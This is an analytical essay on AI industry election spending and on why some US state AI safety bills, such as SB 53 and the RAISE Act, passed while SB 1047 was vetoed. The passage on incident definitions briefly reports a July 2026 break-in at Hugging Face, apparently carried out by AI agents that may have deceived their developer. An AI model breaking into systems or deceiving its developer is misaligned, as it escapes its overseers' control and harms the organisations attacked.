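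### The Bores primary

The two networks fought their largest battle over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's law on advanced AI. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so heavily Democratic that the June primary effectively decided the seat. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who supports AI regulation, funded another committee that spent nearly $2 million for Bores.

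Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, though its side had spent about half as much as Bores's AI-funded supporters. The attacks may have been more effective per dollar than the support. Or Lasher may have won because of his local connections, in which case neither network made much difference. One race isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since Public First probably spent more in response to Leading the Future's attacks.

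### Did spending change the results?

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, but many would probably have won without its help. NDTV Profit confirms that many were in safe seats. If, to use invented probabilities, 40 of the candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without the group's help and the other eight each had a 40% chance, about 41 would be expected to win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4) even if the money had no effect.

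White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls small donations to near-certain winners a "back the winners" strategy. These donations can earn goodwill and raise a committee's success rate. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI super PACs had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the primary money was spent on the winning side. Larger expenditures were therefore less successful, partly because the two AI networks opposed each other in New York, so one had to lose.

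White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive general-election races called. This is weak evidence about AI spending, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million on the losing side was crypto money in a single Ohio race. The count also includes nearly $1 million that Public First had spent on a losing Republican in Alabama, so some of the losing "AI money" came from supporters of regulation.

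Leading the Future's most expensive general election defeat was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date and the committees included. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The money did not protect Graham from a national swing to the Democrats, but she might have lost by more without it.

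That swing also makes Public First's victories hard to interpret. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican after the network spent $600,000 against his opponent, but Democrats were winning similar seats without its help. The network's support more likely made a difference for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her March primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. Primary voters cannot simply choose by party, so that much advertising could plausibly have decided such a close race.

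A more convincing test would use forecasts made before each committee announced its spending. If the candidates a committee supported consistently beat their forecasts by more than similar candidates it ignored, the money probably helped. Researchers would need to examine primaries separately, because UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future expected its money to have more effect there.

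### Fear and publicity

A committee can influence many lawmakers by defeating a few candidates if each defeat frightens others. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent $8.2 million against candidates, nearly all of it against Bores, according to Citation Needed. That spending fits the strategy Haworth described, because a legislator considering a similar bill would certainly have noticed it.

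Deterrence is difficult to observe because it consists of bills that nobody introduces. Several AI bills were circulating in Congress by December, so legislators do not appear to have stopped proposing them. But introducing a bill is an easy way to please voters, and legislators may still avoid a difficult vote. Researchers could check whether sponsorship of AI safety bills fell more after June among members who faced a competitive primary than among those who did not.

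Industry election spending did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Even so, industry donors may need only a few sympathetic legislators, because blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one.

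Spending against Bores also created problems for the industry. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days in late June, which its organisers attributed to anger at attacks on candidates who favoured regulation. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He suggests that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was, though Leading the Future's stated preference for primaries may also explain the low share.

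It is less clear that the spending made voters more aware of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that AI-linked committees in Texas, on both sides, used generic names such as Defending Our Values and obscured their ties to the industry. Advertisements from such committees would do little to draw attention to AI, as Culpepper's theory would predict for companies that prefer quiet politics. News reports about the spending probably did more to raise awareness.

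*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres. The summer's hacking incidents also made people more worried. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Answers to questions that ask only about AI, like this one, are hard to compare with AI's middling rank among voters' priorities earlier in the autumn.

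### Companies that support regulation

Anthropic's donations complicate the contest between industry and safety advocates. The company said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others funded opposition to AI regulation (WYSU, 2026).

Such support can help safety laws pass. Legislators tend to defer to companies because they lack the expertise to judge whether a rule is workable. If one leading developer says it can comply, its competitors will find it harder to argue that compliance is impossible. Companies also lose some of their influence when they disagree with each other. Republicans who distrust regulation may be more willing to listen to a company than to a campaign group. Public First's money gave candidates such as Bores a defence that safety groups could hardly have paid for on their own.

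Critics worry about what the company gets in return. A developer has an incentive to support requirements it already meets and that would cost its competitors more. If a weak law passes with the developer's approval, legislators may consider the problem solved. Opponents can also dismiss safety rules as one company's commercial strategy. Molly White told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

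Dependence on a donor could also narrow what advocates ask for. Anthropic's February donation made up almost a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Amodei opposes a pause, so a group that hoped for another donation might hesitate to demand a pause, even if nobody at Anthropic raised the subject. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Public First may have opposed a pause anyway.

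Anthropic's June proposal gives some support to both views. Compulsory evaluation by people with no financial ties to the developer would constrain Anthropic as well as its competitors, but the company could keep training more powerful models. If legislators strengthened a bill beyond Anthropic's existing practices, continued support would suggest that the company wanted more than an advantage over competitors. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company can also have honest objections to a badly designed rule.

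## Why some AI safety bills passed and others failed

A company's support for a bill matters most when the bill has a real chance of becoming law. No bill on catastrophic AI risk had reached that point in Congress by late 2026. But California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Advocates also helped stop Congress from overriding state laws like these.

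State legislators were already interested in AI before the safety bills discussed here. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440% more than in 2022. In two surveys of about 500 local officials each, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. The state cases therefore cannot show whether advocates can influence a legislature that ignores AI. They are more informative about whether advocates can interest legislators in catastrophic risk, since the laws that states enacted in 2023 mostly dealt with narrower subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and police use of AI.

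The table compares the four best-documented cases.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Removal of the federal moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior attention | High for AI, lower for catastrophic risk | High for both after SB 1047 | High for AI, and SB 1047 was well known | High once the House had passed the moratorium |
| Lead legislators | Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes (Democrats) | Marsha Blackburn (Republican) and Maria Cantwell (Democrat) |
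| Outside campaign | Loud, with AI safety groups in the lead | Quieter and broader, with unions and child-safety groups | AI safety groups and their allies | State officials, child-safety groups and AI safety groups |
| Industry position | Mostly opposed | Divided | Mostly opposed, but leading developers welcomed the final version | Mostly in favour of the moratorium |
| Strength of duties | Safeguards, audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Disclosure and incident reports | Cut to roughly the level of SB 53 | None, but states stayed free to legislate |
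| Executive's stance | Opposed | In favour | In favour after amendments | In favour of the moratorium |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Law, December 2025 | Removed by 99 to 1, July 2025 |

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the bill or helped write it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors for SB 1047: the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Advocates were therefore involved from the start in the bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

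The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to be able to shut it down completely and to publish a safety protocol. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

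Legislators had already softened some of this. In June, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would be safe enough and created a state division to accredit auditors. The final version required "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, and dropped the division. But not all the amendments favored the industry, as legislators also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

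The committee's analysis opened with several paragraphs from a letter published about two weeks before the hearing, in which current and former employees of AI companies warned about the technology's dangers. By then the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, so the letter mainly strengthened the case for a bill the committee was already considering.

Opposition grew over the summer. Trade associations, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator fought the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Critics said the threat of liability would harm small companies. According to *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), people far from California cared about the bill because, without a federal law, it would in effect have set a national standard.

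The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted any solution to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

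Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* gives a simpler explanation, that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". Nobody outside his office can confirm that, but his next decision on the subject helps somewhat because it shows which of his stated objections he was willing to drop.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Its final report, in June 2025, called for more transparency from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Transformer describes the recommendations as mostly similar to the policies Newsom had vetoed, but found no serious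 discussion of legal liability.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before it contained the main duties for developers. The Assembly added those after the report came out. In July the bill gained a requirement for yearly independent audits, which would start in 2030 to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

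In September, the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, which had been in the bill for less than two months. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models they used only internally, though they still had to send summaries to the state in confidence.

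The remaining requirements were mainly about disclosure. The text Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model it releases. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Wiener himself stressed another omission, ending a message about the July amendments with "No liability", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

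Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have brought a penalty of $10 million, and later ones $30 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold. However, the state can impose them without any harm, for instance if a company breaks its own published framework.

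The definition of an incident may matter more. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, with a separate category for models that deceive their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. A developer would probably have had to report such an event under SB 1047, but under SB 53 the duty to report could depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer.

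Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. He said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive, in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The release links the law to the expert report he commissioned and to the federal government's failure to act. He also called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

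Two of Newsom's three reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties fall on even fewer developers. It also ignores where a company's customers use a model. The expert report had dealt only with his third objection, the need for evidence. The cost of the duties therefore probably mattered more to him in 2024 than the size of the models, although having commissioned the report himself must also have made SB 53 easier to sign.

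The legislature's position changed much less than Governor Newsom's. Senators approved the final SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same result as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. In the Assembly, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records 59 votes in favour of SB 53, 11 more than SB 1047 received. A Senate analysis gives a provisional count of 45 to 7. Both bills had comfortable majorities, so SB 53's weaker duties made no difference to whether the legislature would pass a bill.

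### How the campaign changed

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned for SB 53, joined by a new group, the Secure AI Project. Some of the same people also worked on both bills. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Nathan Calvin, speaking for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, promised to keep fighting in a statement that Sen. Scott Wiener's office published. A year later he was at Encode, lobbying for SB 53.

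SB 53's supporters presented it differently from the earlier bill. Wiener's office argued that it would codify the companies' voluntary commitments and create a level playing field. This made it hard for developers that already tested their models to call the rules unworkable. The sponsors matched the bill's provisions one by one to the governor's report, in a statement quoted at length in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The same document lists 48 supporters, including unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California, and eight opponents. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 groups wrote to Newsom in support. They argued that similar safeguards at the start of social media could have made children's lives safer, although SB 53 was about disasters with more than 50 deaths or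 serious injuries.

The industry was less united against SB 53 than it had been against SB 1047. Anthropic had given SB 1047 cautious support and was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, three days after legislators removed its audit requirement. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups such as TechNet still opposed the bill, but they now argued against it mostly in Wiener's office and wrote few op-eds.

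SB 53 became law with much less publicity than its predecessor, which had drawn "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention" (MultiState, 2025). This fits well with Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Companies could not stop the law, but with little press coverage, they got the audits removed and the penalties reduced.

### New York, Illinois and California's next laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The version it passed, like SB 1047, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

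Instead of vetoing a bill, New York governors often sign it after legislative leaders promise to amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul used the months after the act passed to bargain for changes. She signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to remove the ban on risky releases, reduce the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and bring most duties into line with California's new law, SB 53. The legislature adopted the amendments in early 2026. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office to oversee developers, so its law is somewhat stricter than California's.

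If California had followed the same custom, SB 1047 might have become law in 2024 in a weaker form. When a bill fails in one state and another passes elsewhere, the two governors may have wanted similar changes but had different ways of getting them.

Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, requires audits, a provision that California had dropped. Legislators almost certainly voted for it before the break-in at Hugging Face, because the regular session in Illinois ends in May, so the attack is unlikely to explain its passage. A more plausible explanation is that developers already had to publish safety frameworks in California, which made it a smaller step to require that somebody check them. That would be positive feedback of the kind that punctuated equilibrium theory predicts, although one state is weak evidence for it.

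California returned to outside assessment in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, but also as voluntary. AB 1405, from the same month, concerns the auditors. As introduced in 2025, it would have required them to enrol with the state and given people a way to report their misconduct.

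On the day his bill was signed, McNerney said people had learned just that week how dangerous advanced AI could be. The bill dated from early 2025, so that week's news cannot have prompted it. Recent incidents may have helped the bill through the final stage, but they did not force its passage.

### Blocking the federal moratorium

All of these laws depended on the defeat of a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The US House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill, which it approved by a single vote. Few people had noticed the clause. The Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known about it when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have opposed the bill.

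The ban became much better known once the bill reached the Senate. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to it, and 260 state legislators from both parties and 17 Republican governors later did the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and Common Sense Media also campaigned against it. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, tied the ban to federal broadband money, which helped it fit the special rules for budget bills. He then negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with Senator Marsha Blackburn, with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting artists' voices and likenesses, a major concern in her home state of Tennessee.

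Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, after child-safety advocates and other opponents warned that its exceptions were too narrow. Without her, the moratorium lacked the votes, and in the early hours of 1 July even Cruz voted to remove it. Catastrophic risk was a minor theme in the debate. Senators opposed the moratorium to defend the rights of states, children and country musicians, which gave AI safety advocates the outcome they needed.

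In late 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried again to preempt state AI laws by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in December for lack of support. That month Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. But an executive order cannot cancel state laws, and by December 2026 Congress had not agreed on the national standard the White House wanted.

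The House vote suggests that blocking a measure requires some prior attention. The moratorium passed while hardly anyone was watching, though pressure on Republicans to support the president's budget may have carried it anyway. But people trying to block a measure do not have to get it onto the agenda. The moratorium's supporters had already written a text and scheduled a vote, so every senator had to take a position by a fixed date. Campaigners for SB 1047, by contrast, had to find an author, draft a bill and keep it alive for seven months.

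Policymakers were already attending to preemption, so the case is weak evidence against the prior-attention claim, despite the wide margin. It is better evidence that policymakers can make a decision that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk while giving that risk almost no attention.

Advocates also have to defeat every attempt at preemption, because a federal law, once passed, would be as hard to repeal as any other. With a hypothetical 80% chance of defeating each attempt, they would defeat four independent attempts in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

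### Attention without laws, and laws without attention

Public attention helps AI bills pass less than the famous cases suggest. Of the 191 state AI bills in 2023, only 14, or about 7%, became law that year. SB 1047 failed despite being the most widely discussed state AI bill of its time. In Congress, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on evaluating advanced models and the two bills to ban superintelligence all received publicity, but none had reached a floor vote by late 2026.

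Bills that drew less attention often did better. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks. One law from that period requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. Few people outside the industry had heard of it, and it placed a lasting duty on the same companies that were fighting SB 1047.

Strict duties can lead to both publicity and failure, because they give companies more reason to resist a bill and journalists more to write about. A link between the two therefore doesn't show that publicity harms a bill. In the earlier state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied, agreement between the parties shrank as lobbying became better organised. Both California bills lost support in the Senate between the first vote and the last, although legislators had added SB 53's main duties between those votes.

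### Weighing the explanations

Five factors might explain why some of these bills passed: prior attention, weaker demands, industry consent, incidents, and learning from an earlier defeat. The table has only four cases, which is too few to separate the effects of five factors that can combine in 32 ways, even if each is simply present or absent. The cases are also related. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom decided the fate of both and of SB 813, and New York's negotiators borrowed from California. Many of the same companies and campaign groups were involved each time. The state laws are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would be.

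Prior attention explains the least, because it was high in every case, including the failure. It may well have been necessary, but testing that would require a case where it was low.

Incidents also explain little about which bills passed. Newsom and Hochul signed their laws before any event comparable to the July 2026 break-in, and Illinois legislators had probably voted by then. After the break-in, California added a voluntary scheme and the White House introduced a voluntary accord. States evidently did not need a serious incident to pass binding laws, and by December the break-in had not been enough to produce a binding federal law.

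The explanation that best fits the facts is that the bills that passed required less of companies. California and New York both dropped the ban on risky releases before a law took effect. The main exception is the audit requirement in Illinois, which shows that later laws do not always require less. The effect of weaker requirements is hard to separate from that of industry consent, since companies accepted SB 53 partly because it required little of them. SB 53 passed even though the main trade groups opposed it to the end. Support from one leading developer and weaker opposition from the rest seem to have been enough.

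The effect of learning from defeat is also hard to separate from the effect of weaker demands, because Wiener and his allies learned partly to ask for less. They learned other tactics too, such as building on the governor's own report and recruiting unions and children's groups. New York's experience partly separates the two effects. Its legislators had no defeat of their own to learn from and passed a strict bill at the first attempt, but the governor then weakened it to nearly the level of SB 53. This suggests that the governors set the limit on what could become law, and that skilful campaigning in the legislature did little to change it.

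California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor, whom companies could lobby in private after the public debate was over, vetoed it. Campaigners who count votes in a state legislature may therefore be focusing on the wrong decision-maker.

To test these explanations on a larger group of bills, researchers would need to list every state bill on catastrophic AI risk since 2024, including those that never got a hearing, and record each one's duties, supporters and publicity before checking whether it passed. Bills that copy SB 53 almost word for word would be especially useful, because their demands are nearly the same and differences in outcome would have to come from something other than those demands.
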